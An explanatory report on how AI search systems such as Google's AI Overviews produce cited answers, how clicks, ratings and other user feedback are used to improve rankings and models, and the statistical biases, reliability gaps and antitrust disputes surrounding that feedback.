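# Steering AI search answers with user feedback, and how that feedback can be manipulated

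## How AI search works and where user feedback enters

AI search systems retrieve web documents for a query and have a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text) write an answer from them, usually with citations. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary results, are the most widely seen example. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) cite Google's figure of more than two billion users. They sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026, and an overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Google also runs a conversational version called AI Mode, and Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot offer similar services.

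After reading an AI search answer, people may open a source or ignore it, press a thumbs-up button, rephrase their question, or close the page. These actions give some indication of what they thought of the answer. Search companies have used such feedback for decades to improve how they rank links. It is less clear whether it can improve written answers, because people may like an answer without being able to tell whether it is true.

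### From query to cited answer

Google's guide *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search* (2026) illustrates the first step with the query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". A language model turns this into several narrower searches, such as one for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Google calls this query fan-out. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google's senior vice president Nick Fox has spoken of tens, hundreds or even thousands of sub-queries for a single request in AI Mode. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another technique, in which the model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system uses that draft as its search target.

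Next, the system looks up each sub-query in its index, the stored collection of web pages it can search. *NExT-Search* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system usually retrieves short passages rather than whole pages. In the sample program in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a first pass collects 200 candidate passages, and a second ranking step selects which ones go to the language model with the question. For the lawn query, the selected passages might be a few paragraphs from gardening sites and some text from a product page.

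Clicks that improve the ordinary search ranking can improve the AI-written answer only to the extent that the answer draws on that ranking. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) states that the company's core web ranking systems are part of the process that produces these answers. PPC Land reports that experiments by the agency DEJAN suggested that AI Mode uses a faster, lower-quality retrieval layer, though Google has not confirmed this. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

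In the last step, the language model writes the answer from the passages and adds citations. Engineers call the whole process retrieval-augmented generation. Its weakness is that errors in one step affect the steps after it. A single light round of retrieval often misses some of the passages a question needs, and *Faithful in Steps* (2026) describes how this gap harms both the answer and its citations. If the lawn search finds nothing on when to spray, the model can only leave out the timing or fill it in from its training.

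A citation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,481 AI Overviews on health questions in September 2026 and estimated that the cited page supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, give or take about twelve points. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, an instruction none of the cited pages contained. Xu and colleagues found that only 11.0% of 98,020 claims lacked support, but their queries were simpler, and they compared each claim with all the pages an overview cited, which is an easier test to pass.

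A search engine that returns a page of ranked links has fewer steps. It retrieves and orders documents, and the user opens some, compares them and decides whom to believe. Each click concerns one document, so the search engine can use it directly to correct the ranking. A thumbs-down on a written answer applies to the whole answer and does not show whether the splitting, the retrieval or the writing went wrong.

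### What reliability means

An answer is reliable to the degree that it is correct, its cited sources support it, and it makes clear what could not be established. Reliability is easy to confuse with three other qualities. Relevance is how well the answer fits the question. Satisfaction is how content the user is with the answer. Engagement is how much the user uses the service, which companies measure in clicks, time spent and return visits.

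A case from January 2026 shows how far these can diverge. The Guardian tested health searches on Google, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Gizmodo reported that Google's AI overviews gave many numbers with little context and did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. They also omitted a warning that the British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, considers essential, which is that a person with serious liver disease can have normal test results. Edwards (2026), in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws*, relays the charity's concern about false reassurance. According to the British charity DRWF, experts feared that seriously ill people would think their results were normal and skip follow-up appointments.

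Suppose that a patient with liver disease makes this search and finds that their own figures fall inside the range. The overview is relevant, since the patient wanted a range and got one. It probably satisfies, because it is quick and the news is good. Engagement depends on the measure: the patient clicks on nothing, but may well come back to Google with the next test result. The answer is nonetheless unreliable, and the patient has no way of noticing. (No one measured what real users felt about these overviews, so the patient's contentment is an assumption, though a modest one.)

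Google disputed the criticism. Its clinicians reviewed the queries and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites, ARY News reported. Google did remove the overviews for two of the liver queries. Its defence may be right about the individual facts, but an answer can mislead as a whole even when every number in it matches the cited page, which is why the definition includes openness about limits. Agnoli and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to grade overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found that missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had also named in advance a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim.

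The same study's results are a reason to keep correctness and citation support separate in the definition. Across the whole sample, an overview's accuracy was almost unrelated to the share of its statements that the sources supported. One possible explanation is that the system writes an answer first and then finds matching pages, but the researchers could not test this.

Published claims about AI search often concern satisfaction or engagement, neither of which measures reliability. The evidence on satisfaction is also mixed. Google reports that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results. But Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which the overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and did not increase the satisfaction users reported.

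### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose. Each AI Overview has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down at the bottom. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that a user who presses the thumbs-down can then choose a category of problem and describe it in a text field, and that Google receives the search query and its results along with the complaint. Users can also give explicit feedback by choosing between answers. In November 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests A New Version Of AI Mode* reported that Google was showing searchers two AI Mode responses side by side and asking which they preferred.

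Conversation adds a third form of feedback, since users can type what they think. Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024), in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, distinguish thanks and praise, which are easy to interpret, from negative remarks, which are more varied and more useful. A user may point out which part of the answer is inaccurate, or may only express frustration. A written correction is far more useful than a thumbs-down for repairing the system, but writing one takes knowledge and effort.

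Implicit feedback is behaviour that the search company interprets as a judgement. In ranked search, it includes clicks, skipped results, time spent on a page and cursor movements. AI search adds follow-up questions and changes of topic. Rewording a query within the same session often means the first answer failed. Leaving is the hardest signal to interpret, as Aliannejadi and colleagues note, because people leave both when they have what they need and when they have given up.

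This feedback can also come from software. *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback* (Ai, Dou and Zhang, 2025) extends the term "user" to software agents and other programs that query the system, and counts their interactions as feedback.

### How feedback changes later answers

Feedback can affect what a system shows next in four main ways, which differ in what they change and how many people see the result.

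The oldest way to use feedback is to retrain the ranking model. The company converts its logs into training examples, treating documents that users clicked as good matches for a query and documents they skipped as poor ones. It makes some correction for the fact that people click on higher results partly because they see them first. Dai and colleagues describe daily updates as common practice in industry, with each day's training starting from the previous day's model and the new version going into service when training ends. They propose doing the same for AI search, using passages that users have marked as relevant or filtered out, but they report no experiment.

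**Preference tuning.** Here the feedback changes the language model itself. Developers first collect judgements, such as which of two answers to the same question a person preferred. People cannot judge every answer a model might write, so the developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer by how much it predicts people would like it. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. Ai and colleagues reduce the process to two steps, collecting rewards and optimising the model against them. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

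Preference tuning on one topic can change a model's answers on others, even for users who never rated anything. If people reliably prefer confident answers about lawns, the model may become more confident about liver tests too. A reward model trained on ratings from satisfied users will give a high score to whatever satisfied them. If they did not notice that the warning about normal results was missing, their ratings would not train the reward model to favor answers that include it.

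The reward can also be based on something other than approval. Google says that when it trains AI Mode, it rewards statements that are more likely to be accurate and that are supported by the model's inputs. *Faithful in Steps* applies preference tuning to how a model splits queries. It generates several plans for breaking up a question, counts how many of the passages known to be necessary each plan retrieves, and uses a plan that finds more of them as the preferred example.

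With **stored personal memory**, a system keeps a record of one person's habits and preferences and adds it to the model's input the next time that person asks something. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Dai and colleagues imagine a profile built from searches, clicks and browsing history, which might record that a user puts convenience above cost when booking a room. The effect can be immediate and is normally limited to one account. AI Mode does something similar on a smaller scale, within a conversation. Google explains that if a user compares cats and dogs and then asks which lives longer, AI Mode takes the second question to be about cats and dogs.

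**Launch decisions.** Companies also use feedback to choose between finished versions of a system. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version or the new one and compares how the two groups behave. No model learns from individual clicks in such a test, but the result can decide what everyone sees afterwards. The side-by-side vote in AI Mode serves the same purpose, except that each person sees both answers. When Google changed how links appear in its AI answers in May 2026, it promised to keep improving them "based on what works best for you" (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Improves Links Within AI Mode & AI Overviews In 5 Ways*, 2026). Much depends on how "what works best" is measured, since a test that counts return visits will select for engagement, while one in which specialists check the answers could select for reliability.

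Outsiders cannot easily tell how a given signal is used. Google says it uses people's searches and feedback to develop generative AI in Search and related machine learning technologies, and that trained reviewers do part of the work. In that statement, Google does not specify whether a thumbs-down becomes training data, a statistic in a launch decision, or a report for an engineer to read.

### The feedback loop

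Together the routes close a circle:

answer shown → user behaviour → stored data → changed ranker, model, memory or product → next answer

In ranked search, more use produces more data, which improves the ranker and attracts more use. Dai and colleagues call this cycle the data flywheel. They argue that AI search has weakened it, because a short reaction to a finished answer carries less information than a series of clicks on a list of results.

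The second difficulty is in the first arrow. The answer affects what users can go on to do, and there is no data on what they don't do. Agnoli and colleagues note from earlier research that people who see an AI Overview click on fewer links and rarely check the summary against its sources. Someone who might have found a contradiction on the third page in the list never opens it, so they don't come back to press the thumbs-down.

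Google's logs would show the liver patient who skips an appointment as a search that ended without a complaint. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record of the harm exists outside the platform. In the liver case, journalists found the fault by running the searches themselves and showing the answers to people who knew the disease.

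## Learning from clicks in ranked search

Clicks on ranked links are plentiful and easy to collect, and they come from the people who typed the query. But a click depends on a result's position on the page as well as on what the result offers. The simulated clicks in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), which closely match real logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, fall from 42.3% for the top result to 15.8% for the second and 3.9% for the tenth. Part of this drop occurs because a good search engine puts better results higher. The rest comes from the layout, so a model that treats every click as a sign of quality will also learn the effect of position.

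### What people look at before they click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked where people looked on a page of search results. They asked 34 Cornell University undergraduates to answer ten questions with Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and got usable eye-tracking data from 29 of them. The students looked at the first two results about equally often and paid less attention to anything further down. Before clicking on the top result, they had looked at the second in 56.8% of cases, the third in 30.2% and the sixth in only 4.3%. When nobody clicks on the sixth result, the most likely reason is often that nobody looked at it. Higher results get more clicks because more people see them, an effect researchers call **position bias**.

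The students saw the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more, so position bias cannot explain the difference. Either Google's first result was usually better, or the students clicked on it because Google had put it first. To find out which, the researchers recruited 22 more students and showed one group Google's normal order, another the top two results swapped, and a third the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected that any pages had been altered. Separate judges then ranked the snippets (the title and short excerpt shown for each result) by how promising they looked.

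With the results in their normal order, when the judges preferred the first result, students who clicked on just one of the top two chose it 19 times out of 20. When the judges preferred the second, students chose it only 2 times out of 7. With the top two results swapped, students still picked the upper link in 10 of the 17 cases where the judges preferred the lower one. Joachims and colleagues call this **trust bias**, meaning that people click on a result partly because they trust the search engine to have put the best one first. The counts are small, but the gap between 19 in 20 and 2 in 7 is unlikely to be due to chance.

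The reversed lists showed that a click also depends on the other results around it. Students clicked less often (0.64 times per query, against 0.80 in the normal order), and they clicked on results that the judges rated lower. A click is therefore easier to interpret as a comparison than as an endorsement. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, they probably prefer the third. In the first round, preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time.

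That rule is also biased. A skipped result always sits above the clicked one, so the rule can only produce evidence against the current order. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) points out that a model trained on such preferences tends to reverse the ranking.

### Correcting clicks for position

Their alternative starts from a simple account of how a click comes about, known as the examination model:

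P(click) = P(seen at rank k) × P(attractive)

The first factor is the **propensity**, the probability that a user sees a result at a given rank. The second is the result's attractiveness, the probability that someone who sees it clicks on it. A search engine can observe only the product of the two, but if it knows the propensity, it can divide the product by the propensity to get the attractiveness.

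Suppose page A is at rank 1, where everyone sees it, and gets 300 clicks per 1,000 queries. Page B is at rank 2, where people see it half the time, and gets 200. A ranks higher by raw clicks, but dividing each count by the page's propensity, the probability that a user sees it, gives 300 ÷ 1 = 300 for A and 200 ÷ 0.5 = 400 for B, so B ranks higher after the correction.

The division works because only the 500 people who looked at B could click on it. Each of its 200 clicks therefore counts twice, once for the person who clicked and once for a similar person who never looked that far down. Any single search may give a misleading weight, but the errors cancel out over many searches. Joachims and colleagues proved that the corrected clicks give, on average, the same measure of a ranking's quality as complete knowledge of what each user found relevant. The proof requires that every relevant result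 has some chance of being seen.

They tested the method on a Yahoo collection of search results that people had already rated, using simulated clicks, about a third of which fell on irrelevant pages. The corrected model kept improving as clicks accumulated and approached the performance of a model trained directly on the ratings. The uncorrected model hardly improved, because each new batch of clicks contained the same bias as the last. It did better than the corrected model only when clicks were scarce. If one person in a hundred sees a result, the correction counts a single stray click on it as a hundred, which makes estimates from small samples erratic. Engineers usually limit this effect by setting a minimum propensity.

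The method also worked outside the simulation. A ranking trained on 21 days of clicks from a live search engine for scientific articles did significantly better with users than the hand-tuned ranking already in use.

### Estimating how often people see a result

A search engine can't observe which results its users look at, so it has to infer propensities from clicks. The most direct way is to move a page to a different rank and measure how its click rate changes. For seven days, Joachims and colleagues swapped the top result on the scientific search engine with one from a randomly chosen rank among the first 21. The page itself stayed the same, so any change in its click rate came from its position. If page A gets 300 clicks per 1,000 queries at rank 1 and 150 at rank 2, people see rank 2 half as often as rank 1. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every propensity by the same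 number doesn't change the order of the corrected scores.

Each swap gives a user a worse results page. A less harmful option is to search old logs for pages that appeared at several ranks, for instance because an A/B test compared two ranking models. This works less well if the search engine moved a page for a reason such as a sudden news story, because the page's appeal may have changed along with its rank.

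**Interleaving** compares two complete rankings without using propensities. The search engine mixes results from both into one list and checks which ranking's results get more clicks. Neither ranking gets better positions overall, so position bias affects both about equally.

In **online learning to rank**, the system runs such experiments continuously. It makes small random changes to its ranking while people are using it and keeps the changes that get more clicks. This provides evidence that stored logs cannot supply about pages the current ranking rarely shows, but some users get worse results while the system is learning.

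### When the correction fails

Division cannot help a page that nobody sees, such as one at rank 300, because it has no clicks to multiply. The lack of clicks does not show whether people would have liked the page.

Trust bias is harder to remove than position bias. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that dividing by propensities cannot correct for it except in trivial cases. In the worked example, suppose that 100 of page A's 300 clicks came from people who would have clicked on anything at the top. Everyone sees rank 1, so its propensity is 1 and the division leaves all 300 clicks in place. The paper's solution lowers the scores of results at ranks where trust bias is strong, as well as reweighting their clicks.

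A wrong propensity can also promote the wrong page. If 80% of users see page B, rather than half, its corrected score is 250 and A should stay on top. B should rank first only if fewer than two thirds of users see it. Joachims and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating small propensities was fairly harmless, whereas underestimating them could damage the ranking.

Sometimes the logs do not contain enough information to separate relevance from the effect of position. Many companies estimate both at once with a two-tower model, which uses one neural network for relevance and another for position. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows when this can succeed. If A always appears at rank 1 and B always at rank 2, their 300 and 200 clicks could equally well mean that people often overlook B but like it when they see it, or that everyone sees B and fewer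 people want it. To tell these apart, the logs must contain the same page, or at least similar pages, at different ranks.

This is a problem for a good search engine, because there is little reason to move its best pages around. Earlier experiments found that models trained on clicks got worse as the ranking that collected those clicks got better. According to Hager and colleagues, a strong ranking does no harm in itself if the model describes users' behaviour correctly. If the model is wrong, the ranking can amplify its errors, particularly when they are related to where pages appear.

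Gupta's (2025) thesis, *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, limits how much harm a new ranking can do. Existing safety methods guarantee that a new ranking will perform at least as well as the current one, but only if users click in the way the method assumes. The thesis develops a method whose guarantee does not depend on that assumption.

### Tests on Baidu's search logs

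Most of the evidence for click correction comes from simulations, in which researchers decide how the artificial users behave. Baidu made a harder test possible by releasing logs of more than 1.2 billion real search sessions from April 2022, along with about 7,000 queries with expert-graded results. Baidu's researchers tried four correction methods, and none did significantly better overall than a model trained on raw clicks.

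In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) suspected a problem with the original test. Shuffling the graded results at random gave a better score than any of the original models, and more than 20% of the documents in the logs were placeholders with no useful content. The researchers cleaned the data and compared six correction methods with uncorrected training on about 1.8 million sessions.

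The corrected models that the researchers could check consistently predicted clicks better. But when the rankings were compared with the experts' grades, the gains were tiny or absent, and some methods made the ranking worse. It mattered much more whether a model learned from each result separately or from the whole list at once. The researchers also trained language models from scratch to rank the results, and the best of these used no position correction. BM25, a decades-old formula that matches the words of a query to those of a page, produced rankings closer to the experts' grades than any model they trained on clicks.

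A lack of position bias does not explain this, since four ways of estimating the bias all showed a similarly strong effect. Hager and colleagues suggest several other explanations. The clicks came from the top ten results, whereas the experts had graded pages drawn from the top 1,000, many of them presumably much less relevant. Only 12.7% of the test queries appeared in the training data. Users and experts may also have wanted different things, in which case a model that learned perfectly from the users would still do badly on the experts' test.

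De Haan and Hager (2024) reanalysed the logs in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* and added a model trained on the experts' grades. The scores below add up the grades of the top ten results, with less weight for lower positions, so higher is better.

| How the ranking was made | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 6.67 |
| Trained on raw clicks | 7.46 |
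| Trained on clicks, corrected for position | 7.62 |
| Trained on experts' grades | 10.95 |

Correcting for position added 0.16 points, while replacing clicks with expert grades added about 3.5. The comparison favors the expert-trained model, which was trained on the same kind of grades used in the test. But that model had far less training data, and a slightly better estimate of position bias would not close so wide a gap. De Haan and Hager also tried two methods for separating a page's relevance from its usual position, and neither helped.

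Newer methods have improved the scores only a little. *RewardRank* (2025) reports 8.42 on real Baidu clicks, against 8.23 for the best uncorrected model from the earlier tests.

*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) reports results more favourable to clicks. The study compared clicks with relevance labels written by a language model, using logs from Baidu and Sogou, another Chinese search engine. Correcting for position alone again made almost no difference. But models trained on clicks did better on frequent queries, while models trained on the language model's labels did better on the rest. On Baidu's rare queries, the click-trained model scored 0.571 and the label-trained model 0.621, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

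The researchers' explanation is that a frequent query usually returns ten pages that all match it, so the remaining task is to judge which is best. Clicks helped with this because people respond to signs of authority and quality that the language model tended to miss. Rare queries get too few clicks to learn much from. Training on both signals, with more weight on clicks for frequent queries, improved results for queries of every frequency.

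### Click data in the Google antitrust case

Click data can still be commercially valuable, despite the modest gains on Baidu's logs. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and he described user data as a critical input at every stage of the search process. Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and nineteen times as many on mobile devices. It collected as much user data in 13 months as Microsoft's Bing would in more than 17 years.

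Yu and colleagues' results suggest that volume matters so much partly because clicks are least useful for rare queries, and a company with far more traffic has fewer queries that are too rare to learn from. The court was concerned with search quality and competition, though, and its findings do not show that more clicks make a search engine better at distinguishing true pages from false ones.

In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with qualified competitors, but did not break up the company. Vaheesan (2026) argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that this and a later ruling on advertising technology let Google keep the tools it uses against competitors. (Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government.) Google maintains that it won its position fairly, arguing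 in October 2026 that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others. Both sides asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that Google has told the trial court the government is demanding measures beyond the existing order.

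Binding EU rules announced in July 2026 go further by extending data sharing to AI chatbots that can search the web, as well as to rival search engines (Southern, 2026, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*). Google has appealed, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quotes its objection that the rules would expose people's private search history without sufficient anonymisation.

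Whatever Google's motives for objecting, there is a real trade-off between protecting users' privacy and helping competitors. An unusual query can identify the person who typed it, so a cautious company would withhold or obscure rare queries. But smaller competitors have the least data of their own on those queries.

### Why an attractive falsehood keeps its advantage

Suppose pages A and B from the worked example both answer the question about a lawn full of weeds. Page A gives sound instructions that take a season to work. Page B recommends a homemade spray that is supposed to produce a perfect lawn by the weekend, but the spray also kills the grass. Among people who see each page, 30% click on A and 40% click on B. The correction estimates both rates accurately and moves B to the top.

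The statistics have worked as intended, but they don't measure whether the spray is safe for grass. The propensity is how likely people were to see the page, and the attractiveness is how likely they were to open it once they saw it. A reader who tries the spray may not find out whether it harms grass until weeks after the search engine recorded the click as a success.

Joachims and colleagues showed in 2016 that their method of learning from clicks can work even when many clicks are mistaken. In one simulation, it still outperformed uncorrected training when 59.8% of clicks fell on irrelevant pages. The proof assumes that people who see a relevant page are more likely to click on it than people who see an irrelevant one. That is reasonable for relevance, since people usually know what they are looking for, but much less safe for truth, because someone who could already tell the true page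 from the false one might not need to search. If the false page attracts more clicks, more data will only reinforce the wrong order.

People also decide what to click on before they have read the page. In the 2005 study, Joachims and colleagues asked judges to assess the relevance of both the snippets and the full pages. Preferences inferred from clicks agreed with the snippet judgements 83.1% of the time and with the page judgements 78.2% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the judges assessed only relevance, the study cannot show how often people choose a false page over a true one.

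Searchers have some defences. Yu and colleagues found evidence that clicks reflect authority, which suggests that many people prefer a source that looks trustworthy, at least for common queries. Someone with a weedy lawn might recognise the name of a gardening society and skip the miracle spray. This helps only when the snippet includes something the reader recognises, and the same preference also draws clicks to false claims on respected websites.

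### How early popularity entrenches itself

Clicks affect the ranking, and the ranking affects which pages get the next clicks. Suppose two new pages, C and D, are equally good, and 30% of the people who see either one click on it. By chance, the search engine puts C first and D second, where half as many people see it. After 1,000 queries, C has 300 clicks and D has 150, so a system that relies on raw clicks keeps C on top. After 10,000 queries, the count is 3,000 to 1,500, which looks like overwhelming evidence that C is better, even though the two pages are equally good.

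An early lead can keep a worse page ahead. If D's attractiveness were 40%, it would still collect only 200 clicks per 1,000 queries from second place, and C would stay ahead. Gupta describes the general risk that low-ranked pages get so few clicks that the system wrongly treats them as irrelevant. Anyone who can supply false clicks early can exploit the same process.

Dividing by propensity breaks this loop, since D's 150 clicks become 300 and the two pages tie. It helps much less when a page starts at rank 80, where hardly anyone will see it. This problem may have affected the Baidu data. De Haan and Hager found that the expert-trained model's lead over the click-trained ones was greatest on queries that Baidu's ranking seemed to handle badly. They suggest that Baidu may not have shown users the most relevant pages for those queries, in which case users could not click on them.

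When an AI search system takes its passages from the established ranking, a page that ranks high by luck can supply the text of the answer, while a better page ranked lower never reaches the language model.

The remedy is exploration, which means deliberately showing little-known pages to some users to learn how they respond. For a lawn query, a few people waste a minute on a poor page. But for a question about liver tests, the search engine would be trying out unproven medical advice on patients and measuring only whether they clicked.

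## What user behaviour reveals about a written answer

Someone who searches for "how to get rid of moss" may have a mossy lawn or a mossy roof. A search engine can include pages about both in its top ten, and the user's click shows which one they meant. An AI search system usually gives a single answer, as Aliannejadi and colleagues point out, so it has to guess. If it writes about lawns, a user with a mossy roof has no roofing link to click.

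A written answer also usually appears alone, so users' behaviour no longer shows which page they prefer over another. In *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich (2024) note that the language model takes over from users the job of inspecting documents and deciding which to trust. When users did this themselves, the logs recorded evidence of their choices. They expect AI search to discourage clicks, leaving companies to judge satisfaction from what users type next, and warn that the underlying ranking could get worse as a result.

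### How often people click on the sources

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center measured how rare these clicks are. It followed 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software on their own devices. They made 91,121 visits to Google search pages in March 2025. In April, the researchers repeated the searches, recorded which ones produced an AI Overview, and used the browsing records to work out what each person had done next. About 18% of searches produced an overview.

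| What the user did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

If 18% of the visits showed an overview, the whole panel clicked on a cited source only about 160 times in a month. Google's user base is far larger than the panel, so Google still collects many such clicks, but they come from an unusual minority who look at the sources.

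The 1% is probably a slight underestimate, because the researchers could match clicks only to the first three sources in each overview. They also recorded the overviews weeks after the searches, so some people may have seen a different overview, or none. They counted a session as ended when someone left the browser for at least five seconds, so even a brief absence qualified.

The study was observational, and queries that trigger overviews tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions. The differences remained after the researchers accounted for the query's wording and each person's habits, although the gap in how often people ended their sessions was smaller for questions. Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment suggests that overviews themselves cause much of the drop in clicks. Neither clicks nor ended sessions show whether people found what they needed.

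### Leaving without a click

Search researchers call it **good abandonment** when people leave without clicking because the results page answered their question. To find out how common this is, Microsoft had trained judges watch video recordings of complete search sessions and decide whether each query had succeeded. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that 53.2% of the 1,895 queries without a click succeeded, while 6.5% of the 5,009 queries with a click failed. The sample deliberately included extra sessions that are hard to interpret, such as those on phones or with several queries, so these are not the rates for ordinary traffic.

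The researchers then trained a model to make the same judgements from logs, without the videos. When a user leaves without clicking, the model uses signs that they read the answer: they spent time on the results page, did not scroll straight down it, and did not reword the query as if they were struggling. No single sign is enough, since a long stay may also mean that the person was searching for something. The model achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.68 on these queries, compared with 0.45 for an earlier rule. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures identified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

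Even an imperfect measure of good abandonment can prevent mistakes in A/B tests. In one Microsoft experiment, a new ranking model increased clicks but reduced good abandonment, so counting only clicks would have shown a clear improvement. In another, a click measure fell while good abandonment rose. Both times, the team investigated further before deciding whether to launch the change.

The judges inferred success from what users did, without asking them. Their labels therefore show whether a search seemed to go well, but not whether the answer was true. If a parent read the mistaken advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head and calmly closed the page, the judges would probably label the search a good abandonment.

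### Predicting satisfaction from behaviour

A click on a source is ambiguous too. In ranked search, a visit of more than 30 seconds usually counts as a sign that the page was useful. After an AI overview, the same visit may mean that the overview left something out, or that a good overview made the user curious about a related topic. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces STaRS, a method that uses a language model to choose between such explanations.

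STaRS receives the query, the overview, the text of the ordinary results the user saw or opened, and a description of four kinds of behaviour:

- how long the overview was on screen
- which ordinary results were on screen, and for how long
- which results the user clicked on, and how long they stayed
- what the user searched for next

The model interprets each behaviour separately and labels it as a sign of satisfaction, dissatisfaction or neither. It then predicts the user's rating on a five-point scale. Training rewards the model for predicting a rating close to the real one. It also rewards the model for matching a more capable model's labels for the most influential behaviours, in cases where the more capable model predicted the rating correctly.

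In one case, a user searched for "Conference poster layout", viewed the overview for 42.6 seconds and then searched for "Two-column poster, color scheme". A version of the model trained without the second reward interpreted the long viewing time as a sign that the overview was comprehensive, and the new query as a sign that it was not what the user wanted. STaRS interpreted the viewing time as a sign that the overview was too wordy, and the new query as a sign that the user had adopted its layout advice. The user had ticked "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" blank.

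The researchers collected ratings in two ways. An unnamed search company showed a questionnaire under its overviews, and about 5,400 users rated the overviews for 6,589 queries. In a laboratory study, 31 people carried out search tasks and rated the overviews for 554 queries. The table shows results for 1,318 of the company's queries, which the researchers held back for testing.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error, in points |
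|---|---|---|
| Automatic check that sources support the overview | 0.04 | 2.78 |
| Automatic check that the overview fits the query | 0.32 | 1.49 |
| Language model judging the query and overview | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| Decision trees using behaviour and a quality score | 0.41 | 1.23 |
| STaRS | 0.46 | 1.08 |

STaRS did better than every alternative, but a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and its predictions were off by more than a point on average. The laboratory study's dataset was too small for training, so the researchers gave an existing language model the same step-by-step instructions. Its correlation was 0.41, against 0.33 for the best alternative, but its average error was almost the same as that of the decision trees. Removing the behaviour from its input reduced the correlation to 0.29, which is good evidence that behaviour adds information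 the text of an overview cannot supply.

The first row of the table is the most important for reliability. Four automatic tools scored how well the sources supported each overview, and their scores had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.08 with users' ratings. The tools' mistakes would weaken any real relationship, but similar tools that scored how well the overview fitted the query, and presumably make mistakes too, reached 0.23 to 0.32. Wang and colleagues suggest that a future system could use predicted satisfaction directly as a training reward. On these figures, such a reward would do little to train the system to stick to its sources.

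### Finding the step that failed

Even when a system correctly predicts that a user is unhappy, it still has to work out what to fix. If an answer about a weedy lawn never mentions when to spray, the system may not have searched for the timing, the search may have found nothing useful, or the language model may have left out a good passage. A thumbs-down looks the same in each case. Dai and colleagues see this difficulty in locating the fault as a central reason why AI search cannot learn from feedback the way ranked search did.

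Engineers cannot assume that the most common cause is to blame for a given error. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) analyses 200 errors by one system and attributes 32.5% to retrieval, 31% to writing and 36.5% to the logic that coordinates the steps.

The system's records can help narrow down what went wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes checking first whether the retrieved passages contained what the answer needed. It attributes the error to retrieval if they did not, and to the writing if they did but the answer does not match them. In a simulation with 600 wrong answers, this rule identified the planted cause 91% of the time. However, it requires knowing what a correct answer needed, and for most live queries nobody has written that down.

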